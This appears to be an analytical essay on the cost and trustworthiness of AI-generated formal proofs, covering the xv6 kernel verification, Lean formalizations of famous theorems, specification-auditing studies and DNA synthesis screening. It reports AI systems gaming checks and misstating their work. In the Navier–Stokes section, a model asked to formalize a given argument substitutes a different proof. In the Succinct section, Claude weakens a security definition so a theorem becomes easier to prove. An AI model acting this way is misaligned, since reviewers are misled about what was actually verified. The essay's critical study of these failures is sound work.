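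The xv6 development contains 1.6 million lines for the Rocq proof checker. Tools generated about 331,000 of these, mostly the processor model and the contents of the binaries, and Claude agents wrote the other 1.27 million. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts over 102 days. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer and were often an instruction to finish a particular proof. All the prompts together came to 160,000 words, about three times the length of the paper.

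### A cost per line

The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly. That figure is accurate but understates the full cost, because it leaves out the two researchers and the rented computers. It is also based on flat-rate subscriptions, which may be far cheaper than paying for the same use by the token (the unit of text AI companies bill by).

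A fuller estimate assumes that a person-year costs $200,000 in both projects, that both xv6 researchers worked on nothing else for all 102 days (0.56 person-years), and that the rented machines cost $10,000. For the AI, the low estimate uses the cost of the subscriptions. The high estimate uses the recorded tokens at assumed prices, with 2.5 billion tokens of new input at $5 per million, 171.8 billion tokens of input the system had already stored at $0.50 per million, and 235 million tokens of output at $25 per million. The total is about $104,000, most of it for rereading stored text.

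| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof text written by people or agents | 200,000 lines | 1.27 million lines |
| People's time | 25 person-years, $5 million | 0.56 person-years, $112,000 |
| AI | None | $3,000 to $104,000 |
| Rented machines | Not counted | $10,000 |
| Total per line of code | About $575 | About $19 to $34 |

Both columns include the cost of developing new methods, which is why the seL4 figure is above $400. The seL4 column also includes writing the kernel, whereas xv6 already existed. Without that work, seL4 would probably cost a few hundred dollars per line. For xv6, the time of two MIT professors who have spent years on verified systems is worth more than $200,000 a year each, and doubling their rate raises the range to between $36 and $51. The xv6 proof is still several times cheaper than seL4's, probably around ten times.

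At $20 to $50 per line, a proof would add roughly 10% to 40% to the cost of a carefully engineered kernel like Pistachio, which makes it competitive for code of this kind. An ordinary company might not get the same price, because the estimate depends on two people who knew how to set up the proof and when to overrule the agents.

The size of OSS-Verify's proofs gives a rough idea of their cost. OpenNET's figure of 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with 83 for the kernel-specific parts of the xv6 development. The agents on xv6 used about 186 output tokens for each line they kept. At that rate, a 600,000-line proof would take about 110 million output tokens and cost around $50,000 at the token prices above, or $1,400 at the subscription rate. This is only an extrapolation, and proofs that a program doesn't crash may well be more repetitive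 and cheaper per line. But it suggests that proving a library can still be expensive, particularly for unpaid maintainers.

Checking a proof is much cheaper than producing it. Rebuilding and checking the whole xv6 development takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, whereas the agents ran for 2,153 hours. Anyone who receives the proof can confirm it for a few dollars. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) bases his economic case on this difference, and would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Human review offers no such saving, because a second reviewer who doesn't trust the first has to read the code again.

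### What testing missed, and what the proof missed

The work on xv6 uncovered 11 bugs in a system whose code many students and teachers had read. One of them shows well how a proof can catch a bug that testing misses. On a RISC-V processor, either the hardware records which pages of memory a program has used, or it interrupts the kernel so that the kernel can record them. According to the official processor specification, a machine starts in the second mode, but the emulator on which people had always tested xv6 starts in the first. The kernel never set the mode and couldn't handle the interrupts, so it worked in every test but would have failed on a chip that followed the specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug when the proof required them to account for those interrupts.

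Proofs may also catch bugs that AI reviewers miss. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formally verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a high effort setting. This is a company's account of its own software, so it is little evidence of how often proofs catch such bugs.

The model of the hardware still needed testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, then compared the results with their model. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but in one case the modeled disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. The model therefore left out some possible disk behavior, and the checker had no way to detect this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich widened the model and had to revise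 the disk driver's proof.

### Specifications, models and upkeep

The agents were good at completing a proof once someone had stated clearly what to prove, but poor at choosing the concepts in which to state it. On the file system, they described everything in terms of raw disk-block contents, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the work stalled. The agents finished the proofs after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce the notions of a file record, a directory and a file tree. On several other tasks, an agent added lemmas and case distinctions for days without getting closer, until the researchers discarded its work and wrote a more precise goal. Three of the hardest parts took three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that in every case they had not fully understood the problem themselves when they assigned it.

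The researchers nearly missed a mistake in one specification. The theorem about recovering files after a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original factory contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about recovering a user's files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked the agents to file away the finished projects and one replied that this project was unfinished. Rocq had correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem did follow from its assumptions.

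AI does make specifications somewhat easier to improve. When the researchers were unsure about a draft, they had an agent try to prove it and learned from where the attempt failed, which would have been a wasteful use of a human expert's time. But other projects also found that specifications still take a lot of work. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. *VeriBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write Lean programs with theorems about them, found that all the files from Codex and Claude Code were well formed, but their theorems covered at most about 16% of the reference theorems.

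Modelling existing software has a similar gap. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification and modelling. They cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When asked to model Etcd, a widely used database, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the research paper on which Etcd's design is based. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. The xv6 project avoided much of this risk by working from the binary and an existing processor model of about 21,000 lines. Few domains outside computing already have a model that good.

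The work needed to maintain a proof has fallen more than one might expect. Changing a single line of xv6 can shift addresses throughout the binary and break proofs about functions that nobody edited. The researchers updated the kernel source 26 times, and for the 25 updates they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Together, the 25 repairs used 1.8% of the project's agent time. The longest took 12.2 hours; the source had gained a new check, so the specification had to change as well as the addresses. Most of the updates did not change what the kernel was meant to do, so these figures are weak evidence about software that gains features every week.

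Maintaining a verified project also makes it dependent on whatever can repair its proofs. The developer of *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library with a machine-checked security proof, thinks no production library of this kind should depend on one proprietary AI model for maintenance, but had not yet tested whether openly available models could do the work. A team that loses access to its model still has a valid proof of the old version but may have no affordable way to prove the next one.

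### Whether proofs speed up development

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks proofs can make AI-driven development faster, because agents can attempt optimisations that engineers would otherwise consider too risky. His example, as Lorica recounts it, is the compression program lean-zip. Agents repeatedly rewrote it for speed, and the proof that decompression restores the original data had to hold after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for an implementation written in Rust. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

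The benchmark measures how fast the program runs, but the claim is about how fast people can develop it. Testing the claim would require having a second group of agents optimise the same program with only ordinary tests, then comparing the two groups' time and errors. The xv6 work offers some support of a different kind. The researchers had a fix for a bug in how the kernel reclaims deleted files, but worried that it might break something else in the file system. Once they had proved the kernel correct with the fix, they were confident enough to add it to the official version. They also deleted several checks that the proof showed were unnecessary.

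In both examples the code changed but the requirement stayed the same. Compression is an especially favourable case, because decompression must return the original data however the program works inside. When the requirement changes, a proof can slow people down. Strengthening the specifications so that the `echo` theorem could be proved took many rounds of about an hour each, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich call changes to existing specifications the slowest part of the process. De Moura's claim is therefore plausible for optimising and repairing stable components, but much less so for a product whose owners are still deciding what it should do.

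Cheaper proofs do not answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection that explicit verified software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Kernels and compression programs were explicit software long before anyone could prove much about them, so lowering the cost of proof does not let explicit software do new kinds of task. Nobody can write down the condition that a program must meet to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph correctly, and a cheaper proof does not change that. The xv6 project itself relied on machine learning for the open-ended part of the work, the search for a proof, and nobody had to verify Claude because Rocq checked the result.

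## Theorems checked in Lean: whether a statement is easier to audit than a proof

Unlike proofs about software, proofs in pure mathematics don't rest on models of processors, disks and operating systems. Once a checker has accepted a proof, people only have to audit the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Supporters of formal recasting count on this being much easier than checking the work itself, and mathematics is the most favourable place to test that assumption.

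In 2026 AI produced many proofs, most of them in Lean, that can test whether a statement is easier to audit than its proof. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November has about 17 million lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The note he released with it has four pages, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). Nobody will read 17 million lines, so people can rely on such a proof only if they can be sure, without reading it all, that its formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

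### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, offers a two-line Lean version of it in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In ordinary notation, it reads:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

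This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a and b to be at least 1 would fix it. Lean still compiles the false statement because it is well-formed, but it would reject any attempted proof.

This kind of mistake therefore comes to light as soon as someone tries to prove the theorem, but a mistake that makes the statement too weak does not. Suppose someone had accidentally added the condition that c is less than a. For positive numbers, aⁿ alone would then exceed cⁿ, so the statement would be true and provable in a few lines. The checker would accept the proof, and only a reader could notice that the theorem was no longer Fermat's.

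Few readers would miss that condition in a two-line statement, but they could easily miss one inside a definition. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. Let N be the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(N + 1). No such N exists, because x = n and y = 0 always work, so r doesn't exist either. Lean nevertheless accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Its function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets N to 0 and r to 1 without warning. A reader has to know that convention to see that the Lean theorem and the original text are about different things.

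### How much there is to read

The amount of text that needs auditing varies widely. In the table below, the counts for mathematics leave out Mathlib, and the row for Signal's messaging library repeats the figures for Google DeepMind's proofs about that library's machine code.

| | Lines to audit | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 | 13 million | 6.5 million |
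| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | 43.1 million | About 7,700 |
| Signal's messaging library | About 26,000 | 6.5 million | 250 |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 | Statement only | – |

The length of a formal statement depends mostly on what the library already contains. Fermat's Last Theorem is short to state because it needs only addition and powers, though Anthropic reports that Claude's proof of it contains 29,511 theorems. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and a formal statement of it has to define every group on the list. Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups, which belong to no family. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote the proof in 24 days. The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti,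 and Buzzard counts about 5,600 of them as crucial because they contain the relevant definitions. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines to state, again because Mathlib lacks the concepts. Such statements should get shorter as libraries grow.

At 100 lines an hour, reading the 5,600 lines of the statement would take 56 hours, while reading the 43.1 million lines of the Lean proof would take more than 200 working years. But nobody would check the classification by reading the Lean proof, so a fairer comparison is with the proof that mathematicians wrote. Axiom puts that proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, which is still far more work to read than the statement.

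The difference is much smaller for ordinary technical work. Succinct, a cryptography company, had Claude formalize about 30 pages of arguments for VEIL, its method of adding privacy to cryptographic proofs. Succinct reports that people can have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full protocol of this kind, which is not much shorter than the paper. Its staff still found the audit significantly easier than checking every argument by hand. This makes sense, because someone reading a definition mainly has to decide whether it is the intended one, without testing every inference as they would in a proof.

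Few people have done this reading for the classification. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false and the proof would have failed. But a proof rules out only mistakes that would make the theorem false. If someone had defined one of the families too broadly, the theorem would still be true, and a family that included every finite simple group would make it trivial. Someone therefore still needs to read the definitions after the proof succeeds.

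### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard wants people to ask four questions before they accept a theorem as correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them: whether the code states what its author says it does, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. The article is on a small website that applied these questions to its own proofs.

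Computers can answer the last three, though this can take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. The question about axioms matters because an author could add an axiom that assumes the result. A second kernel guards against faults in the first. In August 2026 Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, published a postmortem on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, meaning a bug that could let it accept an invalid proof. Anthropic ran its Fermat proof through two external checkers, which makes such a bug much less likely to go unnoticed.

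Someone has to read the Lean statement to check that it matches the theorem the paper claims, and sometimes it does not. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of some 290 results with code, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. A reader posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects that the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same problem.

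OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, not that it proved the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished. He has no reason to think that the other results would fail his tests, but for many of them nobody had yet gone through all four questions. So the 13% doesn't measure how often AI mistranslates a theorem, but it does mean that readers learn little from the label "checked in Lean" until someone has read the file.

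Artificial Wasteland found the same weakness on a smaller scale. The site's pages described results as machine-checked, based on 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected them.

These mismatches were easy to find once somebody looked, but subtler ones may appear. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result and experts will take at least 48 hours to detect the flaw. The flaw could be a subtle mistake in the statement or an exploited bug in Lean. To count, the proof must also pass Comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes a given reference statement.

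### Navier–Stokes and the written argument

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It proves that a smoothly flowing fluid, driven by a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity, a point in time at which some quantity becomes infinite. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours. Formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours and about 230,000 lines of code.

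Some critics asked whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. Charles Fefferman's official description of the million-dollar Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem, written in 2000, lists several alternatives. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains that OpenAI claims the two in which solutions break down for some choice of starting flow and force. But most people understand the problem to be about a fluid with no outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls using a force a controversial loophole. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said the problem "has apparently been settled", while OpenAI said it would not claim the money. In November, Alpöge posted a proof for the version without a force, though he has not released its numerical part.

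A Lean statement could match Fefferman's text perfectly without settling this dispute, because the dispute is over the text itself. Experts had studied that page of ordinary mathematical prose for 26 years. If it can still permit a solution that many of them consider beside the point, a newly written specification can't be expected to avoid the same problem.

Bastounis and colleagues separately question whether the Lean proof supports the paper that OpenAI published with it. They distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, the AI is given a correct formal statement of the theorem and only has to find a proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and arguments. An AI that succeeds at the first task may have abandoned the written argument.

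They show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean was right to accept that proof, but anyone who took its acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would be mistaken.

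OpenAI's paper and its Lean code differ in similar ways. Lemma 8.6 bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to a certain equation using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. The Lean bound is weaker but good enough for the final theorem. For a term involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method. Such changes are to be expected when the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the proof. If the written argument contains an error, that test even rewards the AI for replacing the faulty part.

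None of this casts doubt on the checked theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* nonetheless cites their paper as disputing whether the formal statement captures the informal one, which would be a much more serious charge. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers. On a natural reading, that covers the theorem but not every lemma or step. Bastounis and colleagues' criticism matters most to a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 or learn the technique, because Lean has not confirmed the version in the paper.

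The same paper also argues that no AI can faithfully translate every mathematical text. A text may define a number without showing that it exists, as with N above, and deciding whether such a number exists can be harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, and it applies to human translators too. A translator can avoid having to solve this problem by requiring a proof that N exists before using it. This would leave some sound texts untranslated, but it would keep out undefined numbers.

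Practical failures are better evidence of the difficulty. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon disputed this. One examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Another reviewed the algebraic geometry and concluded that the AI had succeeded only with results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. These complaints were about particular books and did not amount to a systematic audit, and models have improved since. AI can also help find mismatches. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to find each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches once the researchers had told it where to look. The researchers took much longer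 to confirm the matches and differences by hand.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI had a proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object and took it to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the Millennium Prize problem on the subject. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written material ran to 1,147 pages.

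In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the committee could leave checking the Lean proof's validity to a computer, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They were still working on that question on November 3, comparing the definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and had finished by November 25.

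The committee found that the formal theorem by which OpenAI wanted its claim judged was "initially a bit too weak" to show that the object it had built really was Yang–Mills theory. An existence theorem states that an object with certain properties exists. If the list of properties is too short, a different object may satisfy it, just as Smith's factoring program satisfied its specification by returning 1 and the original number. The committee formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The committee also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a fault that proof checkers are not designed to detect.

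Auditing the statement was probably much less work here than checking 1,147 pages, but it still occupied some of the few people qualified to do it. Besides reading the statement, they had to think of further properties that a genuine Yang–Mills theory should have and check whether this one had them.

### How well people read formal statements

Succinct found the trusted base harder to produce than the proofs. Claude could write proofs with little supervision because Lean rejected the wrong ones, but nothing rejected wrong definitions. Claude had trouble inventing the right concepts and could not formalize interactive protocols, so people designed that formalization by hand. Claude also repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which is like confusing "every lock has a key that opens it" with "one key opens every lock", and the two orders look almost the same in symbols.

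Another mistake made the theorem easier to prove than it should have been. A protocol has to be secure against cheating participants, but Claude defined cheaters who lacked some of the information that real ones would have by that stage. Succinct's staff found most of these problems only after building a tool that displayed the Lean code beside the English version. They now recommend that people write the trusted base themselves and leave only the proofs to the AI. Even so, the project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with perhaps ten times for formalization by hand, and it exposed an error in one of the paper's privacy claims.

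Succinct's staff were experts reading definitions in their own field. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a wider group on specifications of behaviour. They asked 62 people, some from formal-methods research groups and others from the general public, to judge rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that must hold at certain times. For example, a formula might require a robot's height to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

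Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Each case had a starting position and a specification, shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and still loses. They earned more money for more correct answers.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 33%, but half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer. They were right more than half the time when a specification was valid, but less than half the time when it allowed the team to lose.

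Neither the English text nor the decision tree made a significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Checking that a specification allows the intended behaviour is natural and fairly easy, but safety depends on the harder job of looking for unintended behaviour that it also allows. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well scored somewhat better, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

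Other studies of trained readers are more encouraging, though they set easier tasks. Siu and colleagues cite an experiment in which students on a verification course correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in the specification language Z, but only 63% of its incomplete operations. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman and colleagues, found common misconceptions about a related temporal logic even among researchers who had used it before. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those data and again found that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. They also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or transparent, none of which had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

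The capture-the-flag results don't transfer directly to mathematics. Most participants were new to the task, and each had to work out everything that a rule would permit. Someone auditing the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem can compare it with an agreed statement whose meaning mathematicians have worked out over centuries.

### When the statement is cheaper to audit

Auditing the statement clearly takes less work than auditing the proof when the proof is long, the statement is short, and people settled the statement's meaning before anyone wrote the proof. Most famous conjectures fit these conditions. Checks of definitions can also be reused. Once someone has checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, every later theorem about those groups can rely on that work, whereas each new written proof needs its own referee.

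Reuse also spreads mistakes, because a wrong definition in a shared library changes the meaning of every theorem that depends on it while all the proofs still pass. This is one reason to take seriously the warning from Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, that a hurried attempt to formalize everything would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. They favour a large formalization effort if it is coordinated and done well.

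Auditing a statement has less of an advantage over auditing a proof when people need new definitions for a single use. If they only wanted to know whether one 30-page argument was sound, and had to write and audit a thousand lines of definitions to find out, a good referee might be the better choice. The advantage can disappear when the output is easy to check directly. For example, anyone can check that 14 factors into 2 and 7 by multiplying them, which is quicker than looking for gaps in a specification of factoring. Auditing the statement also doesn't help people understand why a theorem is true.

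A statement is hardest to audit when it might be too weak, because a successful proof doesn't reveal the weakness. Readers then have to test the statement against consequences it ought to have, as the Yang–Mills committee did. The committee could draw on decades of agreement about what a Yang–Mills theory is, but a rule about what an autonomous system may do often has no accepted formulation to compare it with. The auditor therefore has to imagine the plans that the rule wrongly permits, and people in the capture-the-flag study were usually wrong about those cases.

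## DNA synthesis orders: specifying harm when the biology is incomplete

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company a sequence, written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which the company builds and ships. Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A small number of sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins, so someone has to decide which orders to fill. Supporters and critics of formal recasting both chose this decision as an example. The order is already formal, since a program can read it without translation. The hard part is stating which orders are harmful, because there is no agreed definition of harm to compare a draft with, whereas the Yang–Mills committee had one for its theory.

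### What the machine would have to prove

Tegmark and Omohundro raised the example in 2023, while discussing how to stop an AI-assisted bioterror attack. They wanted AI design tools to produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines that "would not operate without a proof of safety". They didn't specify what statement the machine's proof would establish. They were more definite about enforcement, which would rely on secure hardware inside the machine. The hardware could check a cryptographic signature as well as a proof, and it would erase its keys if sensors detected tampering.

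A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues made DNA screening one of their eight worked examples. Their specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and to accept sequences with potential beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. For each sequence, an AI agent would verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a "conservatively specified bound".

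No system can satisfy both halves if they are taken literally. Let H be the set of sequences with a possible harmful use and B the set with a possible beneficial use. A system can reject all of H and accept all of B only if the two sets do not overlap. They do overlap, because researchers who develop a vaccine or a diagnostic test often need part of the pathogen's sequence. The bound on risk removes the contradiction by accepting sequences in H whose risk is low enough. Somebody must then estimate how likely people are to misuse a sequence, and that likelihood depends on who receives it.

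Omohundro later suggested something much more modest, a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. In his comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he wrote that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system for judging which sequences are safe.

### A list, a function or a harm

These proposals mix three different specifications, which demand very different amounts of knowledge.

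| Specification | What people would have to know | What a check could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is on an approved list, or is not on a forbidden one | Which sequences belong on the list, and how close a match counts | That the machine never makes a sequence that the list rules out |
| The sequence has no dangerous function | Which functions are dangerous, and how a sequence gives rise to them in a living thing | Usually a prediction with an error rate; with a sound model, a guarantee about particular functions |
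| Making the sequence does no harm | All of the above, plus who will receive it, what they will do with it, and how bodies and health services will respond | Very little, if the check looks only at the sequence |

The list specification is easy to write formally. If A is the approved list, the machine may make a sequence s only if s is in A. Proving that the machine meets this requirement would involve no biology. Engineers could try to do it with the methods used on seL4 and xv6, by showing that no path through the machine's software reaches the synthesis step without passing the lookup.

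An approved list blocks unknown sequences, while a forbidden list allows them. There are 4⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so an approved list can contain only a tiny fraction of them, and it would block the large share of research that consists of making new sequences. A board could approve broad categories instead, but it would have to show that nothing dangerous falls inside a category, which requires knowing what the sequences do. A forbidden list lets research continue but doesn't protect against unlisted dangers.

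A function specification requires a model that predicts what a sequence will do. OSS-Verify could rely on a formal description of the processor, but biologists have nothing comparable for a cell. They learn the function of many proteins by experiment, and a protein's effects can depend on the organism and what else is present.

Whether an order is harmful depends on the customer's intentions as well as the sequence. A vaccine developer and a terrorist might order the same sequence, and a program whose only input is that sequence must give both the same answer. To tell them apart, the program would need information about the customer, and the world model would have to cover people's intentions. Ammann herself thinks the approach is poorly suited to that kind of problem.

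### Whether anyone proposed simulating a body

Dickson criticized the harm specification, pointing out that a sequence can cause harm in many ways. He argued that even a single virus's effects can be predicted precisely only by simulating the virus and a human body together over several years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated than that one.

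A commenter on Dickson's critique objected that nobody had made the claim he was attacking, and that the advocates wanted to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain pathogens. This is a fair defence of Omohundro's approved list, which requires no simulation, but it works less well for the published proposals. "Provably safe for humans" and a bound on the risk of harmful applications are both claims about effects on people, and a machine that refused every known pathogen would establish neither. Dickson read the papers reasonably, and Omohundro gives up much of what they seemed to promise in his clarification.

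Hatfield-Dodds's objection concerns missing knowledge more than missing computing power. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". According to the talk, scientists don't know what roughly 40% of the RNA in the human body is, and they recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into structures of unknown purpose. If nobody has discovered one of the ways a molecule affects the body, a model of the body will omit that effect, and a proof based on the model can succeed without accounting for it.

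### Ammann's test for cell entry

Ammann applies her general reply, that a model can be right without being exact, to this case. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, she argues, one "just" has to show that it cannot get into human cells. This does not require the impossible simulation needed to know exactly how often an infected person will cough. A program would pair each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus would pass. The model must be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it may wrongly predict entry but must never wrongly rule it out.

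This is a good answer to Dickson's claim about simulation, because it replaces simulating a whole body over several years with a very large number of small, separate calculations. It also weakens Hatfield-Dodds's examples, since a virus that cannot enter any cell cannot interact with the unexplained RNA inside.

But the test covers much less than Dalrymple and colleagues' specification, which explicitly includes toxic substances. A toxin can poison someone without infecting anything, some bacteria cause disease without entering cells, and pathogens of crops and livestock can do enormous damage without infecting people. Ammann's conclusion that a virus is not virulent if it fails to enter cells therefore applies only to viruses that infect humans, though these are among the most worrying cases.

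The cell-entry test would also block useful work. Many gene therapies use modified viruses to carry a gene into a patient's cells, and Ammann acknowledges that the test would rule out some of them. Some vaccines work the same way. She also says that a protein's tendency to bind to human cells is too broad a measure, because it captures many useful drugs. The cell-entry test cannot rank what it catches by severity, since a mild cold virus and a pandemic virus both enter cells.

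To reduce these losses, she suggests that scientists also build up a collection of antibodies able to neutralise each protein that the test flags. Synthesizers would then refuse only the sequences for which no antibody could work. Clinics would make the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring network would look for the flagged proteins in the environment. She calls this an illustration and accepts that it is too hard for current capabilities. The original test aims to prove that infection cannot happen, whereas the extended scheme assumes that people will detect an infection and treat it in time. That assumption depends on factories, clinics and public budgets, which bring back much of the complexity that the cell-entry test removed.

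Even the basic test needs a model that nobody has built. The model would have to cover every protein on the surface of every type of human cell, including variations between people, and have a proven limit on its errors. Programs that learn to predict protein interactions from data have no such limit. Modellers can compensate by treating doubtful cases as dangerous, but every such margin blocks more harmless sequences, and a test that refused every order would still be sound. This is why Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, dismissed as "risible" the claim that "non-vacuous" sound over-approximations, ones that still permit something useful, are feasible. Nobody can settle the disagreement for cell entry until someone builds the model and counts how many ordinary orders it would let through.

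### Screening in 2025 and 2026

In practice, screening relies mainly on lists. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the years after scientists first made a poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily. Such software checks whether an order resembles known "sequences of concern", the official term for stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Federal guidance, summarised in *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* by the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), also recommends verifying that each recipient of such a sequence is legitimate. Because harm depends partly on who the customer is, companies ask about the customer, which takes human judgment.

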